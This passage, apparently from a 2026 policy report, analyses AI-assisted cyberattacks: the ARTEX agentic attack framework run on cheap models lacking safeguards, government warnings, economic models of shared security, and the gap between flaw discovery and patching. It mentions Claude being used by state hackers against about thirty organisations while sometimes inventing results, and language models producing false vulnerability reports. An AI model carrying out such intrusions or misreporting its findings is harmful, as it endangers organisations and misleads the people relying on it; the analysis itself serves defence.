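The FortiGate attacker had to assemble a set of tools with AI's help, but later in the year attackers could download a finished one. In July 2026, a developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an agentic attack framework, as a tool for authorized security testing. The user sets a goal in ordinary language and has to do little else. The FBI said in a warning of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that malicious use had begun by August. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained in circulation.

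Some of these intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. An attack that begins when an office closes can therefore finish long before anyone returns. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, and Martin reports that the NCSC considers this kind of activity easy to detect for now, but that helps only organisations that are monitoring their systems.

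ARTEX has no AI model of its own and works with models from many developers. Where the FBI could see which models attackers had connected, DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models were by far the most common. The FBI attributed this to their low price, adequate ability and lack of visible safeguards. The choice fits the break-even model, in which a low price can outweigh a low success rate. Results for GPT-6.2 Astra show what AI can do, but the prices of cheap Chinese models are therefore a better guide to what criminals were paying in late 2026.

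The FBI linked ARTEX to thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, intruders got into a backup service run by ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT providers, and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations that depended on it.

On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported "numerous" incidents involving ARTEX and similar frameworks. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA advised that the frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes an attacker tries, but do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target.

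At least one attack may be an exception. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers apparently used a framework called Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. The models that solved Zero Energy also devised their own techniques. CISA's description therefore fits the attacks of autumn 2026 but may not fit later ones. But new techniques add little to the danger for an organisation that has left a known flaw open for two years.

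In their notices, the FBI and CISA write "super intelligence", or "SI", where most readers would expect "AI", as in the FBI's public announcement of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). In debates about AI, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. The agencies apply the term to much more ordinary software, so it is not evidence that criminals have a new kind of AI. CISA defines the attack frameworks as tools driven by large language models that use "SI agents", and the FBI's November warning uses the same phrase for ARTEX, which mostly ran on DeepSeek's cheap models.

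### What counts as an AI attack

Investigators seldom see an attacker's screen, so they usually have to infer that the attacker used AI. The FortiGate case was unusually clear because the attacker left plans, notes and software on a server that anyone could read. The software also showed signs of careless AI-written code, such as comments that only repeated the name of the function below them. A more careful attacker would have left less evidence, so confirmed cases probably overstate the share of AI-assisted attacks that amateurs carry out.

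The FBI lists signs that an AI agent may be at work, including fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in file names or in the label that a program sends to a website, but attackers can change that label in moments. Speed is an uncertain sign too, because conventional software such as WannaCry can work fast.

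By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 control panels for the ARTEX framework exposed to the internet. That count excludes panels on private networks and may include panels used by people who test systems with permission. It also doesn't show how many organisations each user attacked.

Percentages can mislead even more. If a security company announces that 84% of ransomware attacks involve AI, it might mean that criminals used a chatbot to translate a message or that AI agents ran the whole intrusion. The FortiGate campaign would count under the first definition but probably not the second, because a person still directed it. A company that sells protection against AI attacks has a reason to prefer the wider definition. The percentage also depends on whether the company classified each attack separately or classified each gang once and applied that label to all its attacks.

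Even a precise percentage would not show that AI had caused more attacks. If criminals carried out 1,000 attacks last year without AI, and 1,000 this year with AI in 840 of them, the share using AI would have risen from zero to 84% with no increase in attacks. Measuring the effect of AI requires the total number of attacks and an estimate of what that total would have been without AI.

### Whether small organisations suffer more

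Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June 2026, partly because AI was finding flaws faster, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation in early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI.

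These statements are compatible. The earlier ones concern attacks of every kind, while the later one concerns attacks with AI, which could have increased while criminals used older methods less. The total may also have begun to rise in the autumn, some weeks before officials noticed.

The strongest sign of a larger total comes from companies that help organisations recover from break-ins. Greig reports that they told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than in the year before. The increase is big enough to take seriously, and it is in successful break-ins, which matter more than attempts. But it covers only one month and some companies' clients. Organisations that hire such companies generally have money or insurance, so a village school that restores its own files would not appear in the figures. The figures also don't separate small clients from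 large ones.

Public reports of attacks also lean toward large victims. The breaches Greig lists are mostly at federal departments, banks and big companies, whose breaches make the news. CISA lists local governments among the victims of attack frameworks, which is direct evidence that AI-assisted attacks reach one group of weak defenders. But its alert contains no count, and a spokesperson declined to say even how many federal agencies had been breached.

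The British government's survey separates businesses by size, but its latest interviews ended in December 2025, before the FortiGate campaign and seven months before ARTEX appeared. It therefore cannot show whether the gap in identified attacks between large and micro businesses has since narrowed, as the break-even model predicts.

A new edition might still miss a large change in the most damaging attacks, because few businesses report ransomware in any one year. In a survey of 2,000 businesses, a rate of 1% means about 20 victims. If the true rate rose by half, the next survey would find about 30, but chance could easily produce that difference. A doubling to 40 would probably stand out. Better monitoring by small firms could also raise the reported number, even if attackers did nothing new.

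Evidence that AI has increased losses is even thinner. An AI-assisted attack can reach many targets but succeed against few, as when Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty organisations in 2025 and got into only a small number. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the practical work but sometimes invented results, which people then had to check. In the ConnectWise case, attackers tried to sign in at 2,250 organisations, but the FBI did not report in its warning how many attempts succeeded. Although the South Korean thefts did harm people, the FBI gives the number of people exposed but no figure for financial losses.

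Losses would grow more slowly than attempts if most of the new attacks hit targets that have little of value. A tally of ransom payments would also miss some of the harm, such as the cost to a clinic that closes for a day to investigate an intrusion into its patient records.

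## When one organisation's security affects another's

A break-in at a clinic harms the clinic itself, but the intruder can also use the clinic's connections to reach the laboratory that runs its blood tests or the hospital that takes its patients. The clinic has little reason to pay to prevent that. Better protection at the clinic can also harm the dentist next door, if criminals who give up on the clinic go there instead. Both effects are externalities. The first tends to make organisations that share a system spend too little on security, while the second can make organisations spend too much as they compete to avoid being the easiest target.

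### How separate efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways that separate contributions can produce a public good. Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and illustrated them with the walls of a city. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on everyone's combined work, safety depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and attackers can cross at the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

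All of these occur in computing. Volunteers who check the code of a free program add to a total effort, since each check makes it more likely that someone notices a flaw. Offices on one network form a weakest-link system when a single guessed password lets an intruder reach them all. Writing a patch is a best-shot task, because one good patch is enough for everyone.

In Varian's model, party i puts in effort x_i, which costs c_i per unit, and gains v_i if the system keeps working. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the system's reliability, the probability that it keeps working. Each party chooses its own effort to maximise

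P(F)v_i − c_i x_i.

A planner acting for all the parties would instead maximise P(F) times the sum of their gains, minus the sum of their costs.

In total-effort and best-shot systems, the other parties free-ride on the one with the highest ratio of value to cost (v/c), so the system is only as reliable as that party wants. That party may not be the one that could do the work most cheaply. A hospital with a great deal at stake, for example, may end up guarding against flaws that the software's maker could have removed for less.

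In a weakest-link system, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so nobody exceeds it. The party with the lowest ratio of v to c sets the level for all. The parties can also settle on a lower level, or on no effort at all, because each may hold back if it expects the others to. Hirshleifer and Varian both expect the parties to reach the highest of these levels, because every party prefers it and a party that moves first can choose it, knowing that the others will match it.

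### A bank and a clinic on one system

For illustration, suppose that a bank gains 20 from a working system, a clinic gains 5, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. Let reliability be

P(F) = 1 − e^(−F/a),

where a is the attack pressure. Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, and if a doubles, the same reliability takes twice as much effort. Cheaper attacks raise a.

A party stops adding effort once another unit would raise its expected gain by less than the unit costs. For a party that gains v, this happens where (v/a)e^(−F/a) = 1, which gives a reliability of 1 − a/v. In the weakest-link case, the clinic stops first, at a reliability of 1 − a/5. A planner would aim for 1 − 2a/25, because the joint gain is 25 and both parties have to raise their effort together, at a joint cost of 2 per unit. In the total-effort case, the bank makes all the effort and stops at 1 −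 a/20, while the optimum is 1 − a/25.

| Attack pressure a | Weakest link, separate choices | Weakest link, optimum | Total effort, separate choices | Total effort, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 at best | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.60 at best | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

At an attack pressure of 1, choosing effort separately lowers reliability by one percentage point in the total-effort system and by twelve in the weakest-link system. The weakest-link loss doubles at a pressure of 2. At 5, even the clinic's first unit of effort brings it no net benefit, so the clinic stops trying and the bank's effort becomes worthless. The system then always fails, although a reliability of 0.60 would have been worth the effort.

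A moderate increase in attacks can make a weak defender try harder, while a large one makes it stop trying. The clinic's effort rises from 1.61 to 1.83 as the pressure goes from 1 to 2, then falls to 0.89 at a pressure of 4 and to zero at 5.

The bank could pay the clinic to continue. At a pressure of 5, the optimum requires an effort of 4.58 from each party. The clinic would receive a benefit of only 3, for a net loss of 1.58, while the bank would have a net gain of 7.42. If the bank paid the clinic 2, both would be better off than with a system that always fails. In practice, the bank would have to check that the clinic did the work, and if several banks used the system, each would prefer another to pay.

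In the weakest-link case, the shortfall comes from differences in what protection costs each party. Varian shows that any number of identical parties can reach the optimum without coordinating, as long as they expect the best of each other. Two identical clinics choosing independently would pick 0.80 at a pressure of 1, as would a planner choosing for them. When costs differ, a weakest-link system gets less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include one that finds protection very expensive. A total-effort system gets more reliable as it grows, since the chance of including a party that finds protection cheap also rises.

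A strong party can also shift work to a weaker one by committing first. Suppose the clinic's gain were 6 instead of 5, and the bank could first announce that it would do nothing. In a total-effort system with a pressure of 1, the bank would do better by making the announcement and relying on the clinic, but reliability would fall from 0.95 to 0.83. Companies that build products on a free program and leave its upkeep to volunteers are in a similar position to the bank.

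The attack pressure in this example is a fixed number, but real attackers respond to what defenders do. Varian sketches a contest in which each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the defender has to spend as much as it can and the attacker keeps fighting. The clinic's ratio is 0.2 and the bank's is 0.05. An attacker with a ratio of 0.3 would give up against both. If its ratio fell to 0.1, it would give up only against the bank.

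Attackers also choose where to strike. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, examine a network that fails if any one of its targets falls, where the larger force always wins at each target. The attacker's best plan is to hit a single target at random, so the defender cannot save money by guarding only the most likely target. In an earlier experiment they ran with a colleague, participants playing the attacker followed this plan more than 80% of the time. When luck played a larger part in each fight, theory predicted that attackers would hit every target, but fewer than 30% of attacks did so.

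### When the neighbours have no protection

The bank and the clinic share one system that works or fails for both. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) study organisations that can each suffer a loss and pass it on to others. In their first example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. Kunreuther and Heal find that, over a wide range of costs and risks, identical parties have two stable outcomes, in which either everyone invests in protection or nobody does.

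Suppose that 21 clinics exchange files. An intrusion costs a clinic $100,000, and a second one in the same year adds nothing to the loss. Each clinic has a 10% chance of a direct break-in. Protection costs $5,000 and stops direct break-ins, but not infections from a trusted partner. Each unprotected partner has a 5% chance of passing on an infection.

If all 20 partners have protection, buying it saves a clinic an average of $10,000 (10% of $100,000), which is well worth the price. If none of them has it, the clinic has only a 36% chance of avoiding infection from its partners. Its own protection makes a difference only if it avoids those infections, so the value of protection falls to about $3,600 and nobody buys it. With 100 unprotected partners, the value would be about $60, which fits Kunreuther and Heal's finding that the incentive to buy protection can approach zero.

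The group can switch abruptly from one outcome to the other. Once seven of the 21 clinics have protection, each of the rest has only 13 unprotected partners. Protection is then worth just over $5,100 to each of them, so they all buy it. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) set out conditions for this kind of tipping among parties that differ from one another, and for cascades.

More frequent attacks can strengthen the incentive to protect in a well-protected group but weaken it in a badly protected one. Suppose the chance of a direct break-in doubles to 20% and the chance of infection from each unprotected partner doubles to 10%. Protection becomes worth $20,000 to a clinic whose partners all have it, but only about $2,400 to a clinic whose partners have none.

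The example probably exaggerates how much the risk from partners discourages a clinic from protecting itself. A clinic hit by ransomware in March may be hit again in June, so protection keeps more of its value than it would if a clinic could be hit only once. Some measures, such as prompt patching, also stop some of the infections that come from partners.

### Backups in place of protection

An organisation can prepare to recover from a break-in instead of trying to prevent one. *Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, distinguishes protection, which makes a loss less likely (a firewall, for example), from self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller (backups, for example). On a shared system, one party's protection can help everyone, but its backups help only that party.

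Suppose each firm in a weakest-link group of identical firms expects to lose 10 if it takes no precautions. Full protection costs each firm 4, and full backups cost 6. If every firm protects itself fully, each pays 4 and loses nothing. If one firm manages only half the full level, the others gain nothing by exceeding it. Matching it costs each of them 2 and leaves an expected loss of 5, for a total of 7, so full backups are cheaper.

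In this example, the firms keep protecting themselves only if the weakest firm reaches at least two thirds of the full level of protection. If more frequent attacks raise the expected loss to 20, the threshold rises to seven eighths. When attacks are more frequent, a smaller weakness in one firm is therefore enough to make the rest turn to backups.

Cooperation is especially likely to break down in large groups. If each firm has a 1% chance of neglecting protection altogether, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of 100. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group even a rumour that one party will drop out can end cooperation.

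*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008) models parties that differ from one another. When two parties depend on the average of their efforts, each gets only half the benefit of its own protection. If one faces unusually high protection costs, it stops protecting itself, and the other is likely to stop too. A small organisation that finds security expensive can therefore lead a partner to spend less on security than it could afford.

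Organisations that rely on backups can still expose others to harm. A billing company with good backups can restore its own files after a ransomware attack, but restoring them doesn't help the patients whose records the intruders copied.

### Diversion to easier targets

One party's protection can harm another through diversion, in which attacks move from a target that has improved its protection to one that has not. The models so far do not include this kind of direct harm. Grossklags and colleagues represent it with a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker always breaks into only the least protected party. Each party wants to be slightly better protected than the weakest one, so no fixed set of choices is stable. The parties instead vary their spending unpredictably, and in almost every version of the game they put more effort into security than a planner would want.

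Defenders can waste much more money trying to divert an attack than the attack itself costs. Suppose an attack will hit the least protected of ten shops and cost it $10,000. If the shops cannot insure themselves and can always buy more protection, the equations imply that each shop loses $10,000 on average, as much as if it were certain to be the victim. Together the shops lose $100,000, of which $10,000 is damage from the attack and $90,000 is spent on trying to make it hit someone else.

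A planner would let the attack fall on one shop, preferably one with good backups, and have the others spend almost nothing on security. A decoy system (a honeypot) would be an even better target, because losing it does little harm.

This extreme result depends on an attacker who can always defeat the weakest party. In another version of the game, full protection stops the attack. If that protection costs no more than self-insurance, every party buys it and nobody suffers a break-in, though a planner might still prefer a single decoy.

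Connected organisations can overspend on defence too. Kovenock and Roberson describe a 2016 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which a virus spreads through a network, and the attacker sees everyone's defences before choosing where to start. Each party therefore has a reason to strengthen its own defences so that the attacker starts elsewhere, and because the parties decide separately, they invest too much in defence overall.

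### Visible and hidden protection

Economists have measured diversion in car theft. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) studied Lojack, a small hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Ford fitted it to certain new models in four Mexican states and its dealers advertised which ones, so thieves knew too. The risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the device, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved to those states.

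Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models, which suggests that many thieves wanted particular cars for their parts. People who steal data to sell or hold for ransom may care less about who the victim is, so one organisation's security could divert more thefts to others than happened with cars.

In American cities, nothing on a car showed whether it had a Lojack device. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that the device was associated with a sharp fall in overall car theft in those cities. Every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. After the device arrived, the rate of car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark, though other changes may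 have contributed.

Buying the device did not make thieves any less likely to take the buyer's own car. Buyers benefited only because police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had it, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars, and usually with less damage. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional device was up to 15 times its cost, so people bought far too few. The device harmed some other car owners in Mexico but helped them in the United States. The main difference was that thieves could tell which cars had it in Mexico but not in the United States.

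Much of an organisation's computer security is visible from outside. Anyone can check remotely whether a firewall's control page is open to the internet, and the FortiGate attacker moved to less protected targets after meeting better protection. Offline backups are harder to see. Suppose that half of all organisations had them and refused to pay ransoms, and that attackers could not tell which ones. In the earlier break-even example with an attack cost of $100 and no cash-out cost, an attacker would need twice as many attempts for each payment. The break-even value would double to $10,000, and the share of targets worth attacking would fall from 20% to 10%, which would benefit organisations without backups as well.

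Hidden protection probably deters computer criminals less than it deters car thieves. NBER reports that the arrest rate for stolen cars with a hidden anti-theft device was three times the rate for other stolen cars. But an intruder in another country who runs into a hidden defence usually loses only the time and money spent on the attempt. When attempts are cheap, attackers can also find hidden defences by trial and error.

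### Sharing information about threats

An organisation can also help others by sharing what it has learned about attackers, such as the wording of a phishing message or the internet addresses an intruder used. This information is a public good, and organisations share too little of it because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a firm spends $500 preparing a report that saves 100 firms, including itself, $50 each. The report is worth $5,000 in total, but the firm that wrote it gets back only $50. The firm may also fear that customers will learn of the break-in.

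Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses a contest between an attacker and a defender, both using AI, to argue that shared information matters more than either side's spending. If A is the attacker's investment in AI and D is the defender's, the probability of a breach is

q = q₀h(A) ÷ [q₀h(A) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(A)·D·s)].

This is the attacker's strength as a share of both sides' combined strength. The starting probability q₀ applies when neither side invests. The factor h(A) is the boost AI gives the attacker, and s is the amount of threat information the defender can use. The factor δ(A) is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, which falls as A rises because attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the "adversarial discount".

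Suppose that q₀ is 20% and that AI doubles the attacker's strength, so that h(A) is 2. Without defensive AI, the probability of a breach rises to 33%. If the defender invests enough to make δ(A)·D·s equal to 1, the probability returns to 20%. If the attacker then adapts and halves that effect, the probability is 25%. The adaptation doesn't affect a defender who invests nothing, but that defender's probability of a breach remains 33%.

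Most organisations have several entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and analysts must divide their attention among them. In the example without adaptation, dividing the same information among ten entry points leaves a 31% chance of a breach at each. If a warning sign at one helps analysts detect attacks at all the others, the chance at each falls back to 20%. Bono's main formal result is that, when analysts' attention is the limiting factor, full sharing of this kind cancels the disadvantage of having more entry points to defend.

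Bono then extends the reasoning to many organisations. A company can connect the warning signs on its own systems, but it needs other companies' data to see that one attacker is targeting hundreds of them. Companies share too little data because each gets only part of the benefit of what it contributes. They also spend too much on private defence, because part of the benefit to each company comes from diverting the attacker to another victim. A planner acting for all the companies would shift money from private defence to sharing. Bono states this as a conjecture, since the formal model has only one defender.

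The conjecture about overspending fits banks better than weak defenders. The attacker in Bono's model picks the target with the highest expected value, which may be a rich, moderately protected company, and such companies have the money and the motive to outspend each other on security. A school that does not install updates is unlikely to be overspending, and cutting its security budget to pay for sharing would leave it worse off.

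Small organisations may also gain little from shared information if they have to act on it themselves. More than half of British businesses do no monitoring, so they have few warning signs to contribute and no monitoring data to check for the ones they receive. Small organisations would benefit more from an email or cloud provider that sees attacks on all its customers and blocks them centrally. Bono similarly expects companies that collect data on this scale to become important. But shared information does not stop a compromised supplier from passing an intruder on to its customers, and can help only afterwards, by revealing what the intruder does next.

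### Shared systems and separate targets

Organisations that share a network or a supplier fit the weakest-link models most closely. When intruders got into ConnectWise's backup service, none of the organisations that depended on it could have prevented the break-in by spending more on their own security. In such cases, customers depend on the supplier's security much more than the supplier depends on theirs.

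A supplier that loses little when its customers suffer is like the clinic in the example, even if it is large and rich. It stops adding protection when its own gain no longer covers the cost. Varian shows that legal liability could make such an organisation take account of others' losses, though in a weakest-link system liability has to depend on whether the organisation took proper care.

The weakest-target game better describes unconnected shops, dentists and small law firms. Grossklags and colleagues suggest that this game fits an attacker with limited skills, or one who wants as many machines as possible with little effort and does not care whose they are. Both descriptions fit many users of ready-made attack software.

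Many organisations are in both situations. A village school may be one of thousands of similar targets and also share a login system with the local council. The situation can also change as security improves. Grossklags and colleagues describe two computers that exchange messages. While either is easy to break into, the safety of the messages depends on the weaker computer. Once both are secure, attackers may target the routes between them instead. The problem then becomes a best-shot one, because the messages can take any route that still works.

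When one organisation improves its security, attackers may turn to another. Cheaper attacks should make this diversion less important, because attackers will have less need to choose between targets. An attacker who can start a hundred AI agents at once may try both a dentist and the clinic next door, so better protection at the clinic would not put the dentist in more danger. Some diversion would remain where something else limits the number of victims a gang can handle, such as a shortage of money mules. Cheaper attacks do not similarly reduce the risk in shared systems, because every additional attempt is another chance to find the weakest member.

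## Why cheaper defence reaches weak organisations late

AI makes software flaws cheaper to find for everyone, including the people who want to repair them. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled this situation and found that when both sides search harder, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. This is more encouraging for software makers than for the organisations that use their software, because a repair protects those organisations only once they have installed it.

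### When both sides search harder

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, and defenders find and fix a share d. If the two searches are independent, defenders miss a share 1 − d of what attackers find, so the number of flaws that attackers can still use is

100·a(1 − d).

If attackers find 10% of 100 flaws and defenders have already fixed 10% of those, nine remain usable. If both shares rise to 50%, 25 remain usable. At 90%, the number falls back to nine, because defenders have already fixed 81 of the 90 flaws that attackers find. But if defenders still fix only 10% while the share that attackers find rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 45 to 81.

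The first increase occurs because two sides that each find only a few flaws seldom find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss the security researcher Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that defenders who look for flaws therefore do little to hinder attackers. In the example, his argument holds when each side finds 10% of the flaws but fails when each finds 90%.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The first may be too pessimistic, because attackers and defenders who use the same AI models may tend to find the same flaws. If both found exactly the same half, attackers would have no usable flaws. The second is too optimistic because, as Murphy and Stone point out, new features, suppliers' changes and even repairs keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that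 defence wins decisively only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

This model treats everyone with an interest in patching the program as a single defender, so a flaw counts as fixed once any of them has dealt with it. Murphy and Stone object that the argument assumes defenders take the risk seriously and can act on it in time. Suppose attackers also learn about a flaw from its patch, and an organisation installs only one patch in five. If each side finds 90 flaws, attackers know about 99, all but the one that both sides missed. The organisation has closed 18 of them, leaving 81 open.

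| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if the organisation installs every patch | Usable flaws if it installs one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 17 |
| 50% | 25 | 65 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |

The rise from 50% to 90% would leave the organisation with fewer usable flaws only if it installed more than 60% of patches. The table overstates the danger in one way, because attackers never exploit most flaws. But it shows why an organisation that is slow to patch may not see the gains that the argument predicts for defenders at the later stage.

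### From discovery to an installed patch

A clinic's booking system might use a free component that contains a flaw. AI speeds up finding such a flaw more than any other step in getting it fixed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

Somebody who knows the component then has to decide whether the report is correct and how serious the flaw is. AI can help by drafting the patch and writing a test that reproduces the fault. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to a fix, because most attacks on companies do not depend on new flaws. A person still has to review the draft patch, since a bad one can break the component for everyone who uses it.

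Once the patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixes. *The Oracle's Gambit* puts the time from patch to exploit at hours, down from days or weeks. If the clinic takes 40 days to install a patch and attackers need 14 days to build an exploit, the clinic is exposed for 26 days. If attackers need only a few hours, it is exposed for almost all 40 days, even though it installs patches as quickly as before.

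The clinic usually can't install the component's patch itself and must wait for the company that makes the booking system to include it in an update. Then someone at the clinic, or at its outside IT provider, has to notice the update and know which machines need it. Equifax lacked a reliable inventory of its systems and left the vulnerable application unpatched. AI could keep such an inventory up to date.

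However quickly the maker writes a patch, installing it can mean restarting machines, and a hospital ward cannot shut down its computers at noon. The update can also break something else, such as the link between the booking system and a laboratory. A large company first tries the update on a copy of its systems, and AI can write and run many of the tests, but a small clinic seldom has a copy to test on. Problems like these are part of why the National Academies expect AI to speed up patching less than it speeds up attacks.

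Some equipment never gets a patch. A medical scanner can work well for many years after the maker of its operating system stops issuing updates. The hospital can disconnect it, replace it at great expense, or keep using it and accept the risk. AI does little to change these options. Whether makers should have to supply updates for longer is a legal question.

Faster discovery can also overload the later steps. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company as a network of connected systems in which new flaws keep appearing and repairs wait in a queue. A team that can repair 12 flaws a week keeps up if it learns of 10 a week. If AI raises that to 20, the backlog grows by eight a week and passes 400 within a year. In the model, an overloaded team also gets worse at choosing which flaws to repair first. The paper concludes that safety depends not only on faster discovery but also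 on how many repairs a team can finish, how well it picks out the flaws attackers will use, and how few systems it exposes or connects to one another.

Discovery can be a slower step than patching. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a different queue model, in which the number of exploits stays limited only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the slowest step, and the number of exploits then grows without limit. That could happen to a large technology firm that patches automatically. For a clinic that takes 40 days to install an update, patching is the slowest step, so better discovery tools would do little to help.

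### Earlier attacks and later patches

Attackers now often use a flaw before its patch comes out. Google's researchers found that the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 but one day before it in 2024, and they estimate seven days before it for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

This average is less informative about small organisations than it seems. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can lower it a lot, and it excludes flaws that nobody attacked. It also counts only the first attack on each flaw anywhere, which may be a spy agency's attack on a ministry. Criminals who want thousands of ordinary victims often come later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before patches arrived in late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.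 Installing the patch promptly would still have protected an organisation that only the later groups targeted.

Patching, meanwhile, has become slower. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw on CISA's list of those already under attack, up from 32 a year earlier, according to the 2026 edition of a yearly data-breach study by Verizon, an American telecommunications company (reported by Hive Security, 2026). They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The median presumably leaves out the majority that were never fully fixed, so the usual exposure is longer.

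The increase in work may explain most of the decline. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation in the same study faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. If these were the same kind of flaw, an organisation that fixed 38 out of 100 in the first year would have fixed 39 out of 150 in the second. It would have done about as much work as before but left more flaws unfixed. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes Verizon's own explanation, that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time".

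Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied. For the first time in 19 years, flaws overtook stolen passwords, which fell to 13%. Verizon's researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, likewise doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Verizon's study covers incidents up to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so its figures describe how far behind defenders were before attack frameworks such as ARTEX appeared.

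In the British survey, still the best comparison by business size, large businesses were about twice as likely as businesses overall to have a policy of installing updates within 14 days. Even that policy is too slow for a flaw that criminals exploit within hours of the patch's release.

The time to react after a break-in has also shrunk. Many criminals specialise in breaking into networks and handing them over to ransomware gangs. Kutscher reports that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A school that leaves a minor virus warning until the next morning therefore has almost no chance of acting in time, where it once had some.

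### Volunteer maintainers

Much of the world's software depends on free components that volunteers maintain in their spare time. A volunteer's patch can protect every user of a component, so a late patch delays protection for all of them. AI has increased the number of vulnerability reports these volunteers receive, and many of the reports are wrong.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a language model can write a convincing but false report of a security flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. If a report takes ten seconds to write and two hours to check, one hour of automatic writing creates 720 hours of work. The sender may mean no harm and only hope for a reward, since some projects pay for reports of real flaws. CIS, an American non-profit that publishes security advice, blames the resulting backlogs for the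 closure of two reward schemes. One was at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the other was the Internet Bug Bounty, which the company HackerOne ran.

Correct reports create work too. Mozilla's paid engineers could deal with 271 flaws, but a volunteer who received that many correct reports would have to choose between handling them and doing other work on the project. In the meantime, anyone with a similar model could find the same flaws. When Carlini and colleagues reported flaws in little-used browser extensions, only one developer replied.

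Overworked maintainers are also easier to deceive. An attacker can offer a repair that looks helpful but hides a new flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites research in which such an attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automatic defences caught only about 62% of the attempts. Someone therefore still has to read each repair, which is the work maintainers have least time for.

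AI could reduce this burden if people who send reports had to do more of the work. A report with a working test and a tested patch takes much less time to check than a confident description alone. Maintainers could also use AI to discard the worst reports, though a filter that wrongly discards one in ten reports of real flaws may leave a serious flaw unfixed.

### Where AI helps defenders

Weak organisations gain most when software makers remove flaws before release. If a flaw never reaches a clinic, the staff don't have to notice an update, install it or restart anything. When Google's AI found the SQLite flaw before release, every future user benefited without doing anything. Users of programs that update themselves have to do almost as little, because they only need to leave updates switched on.

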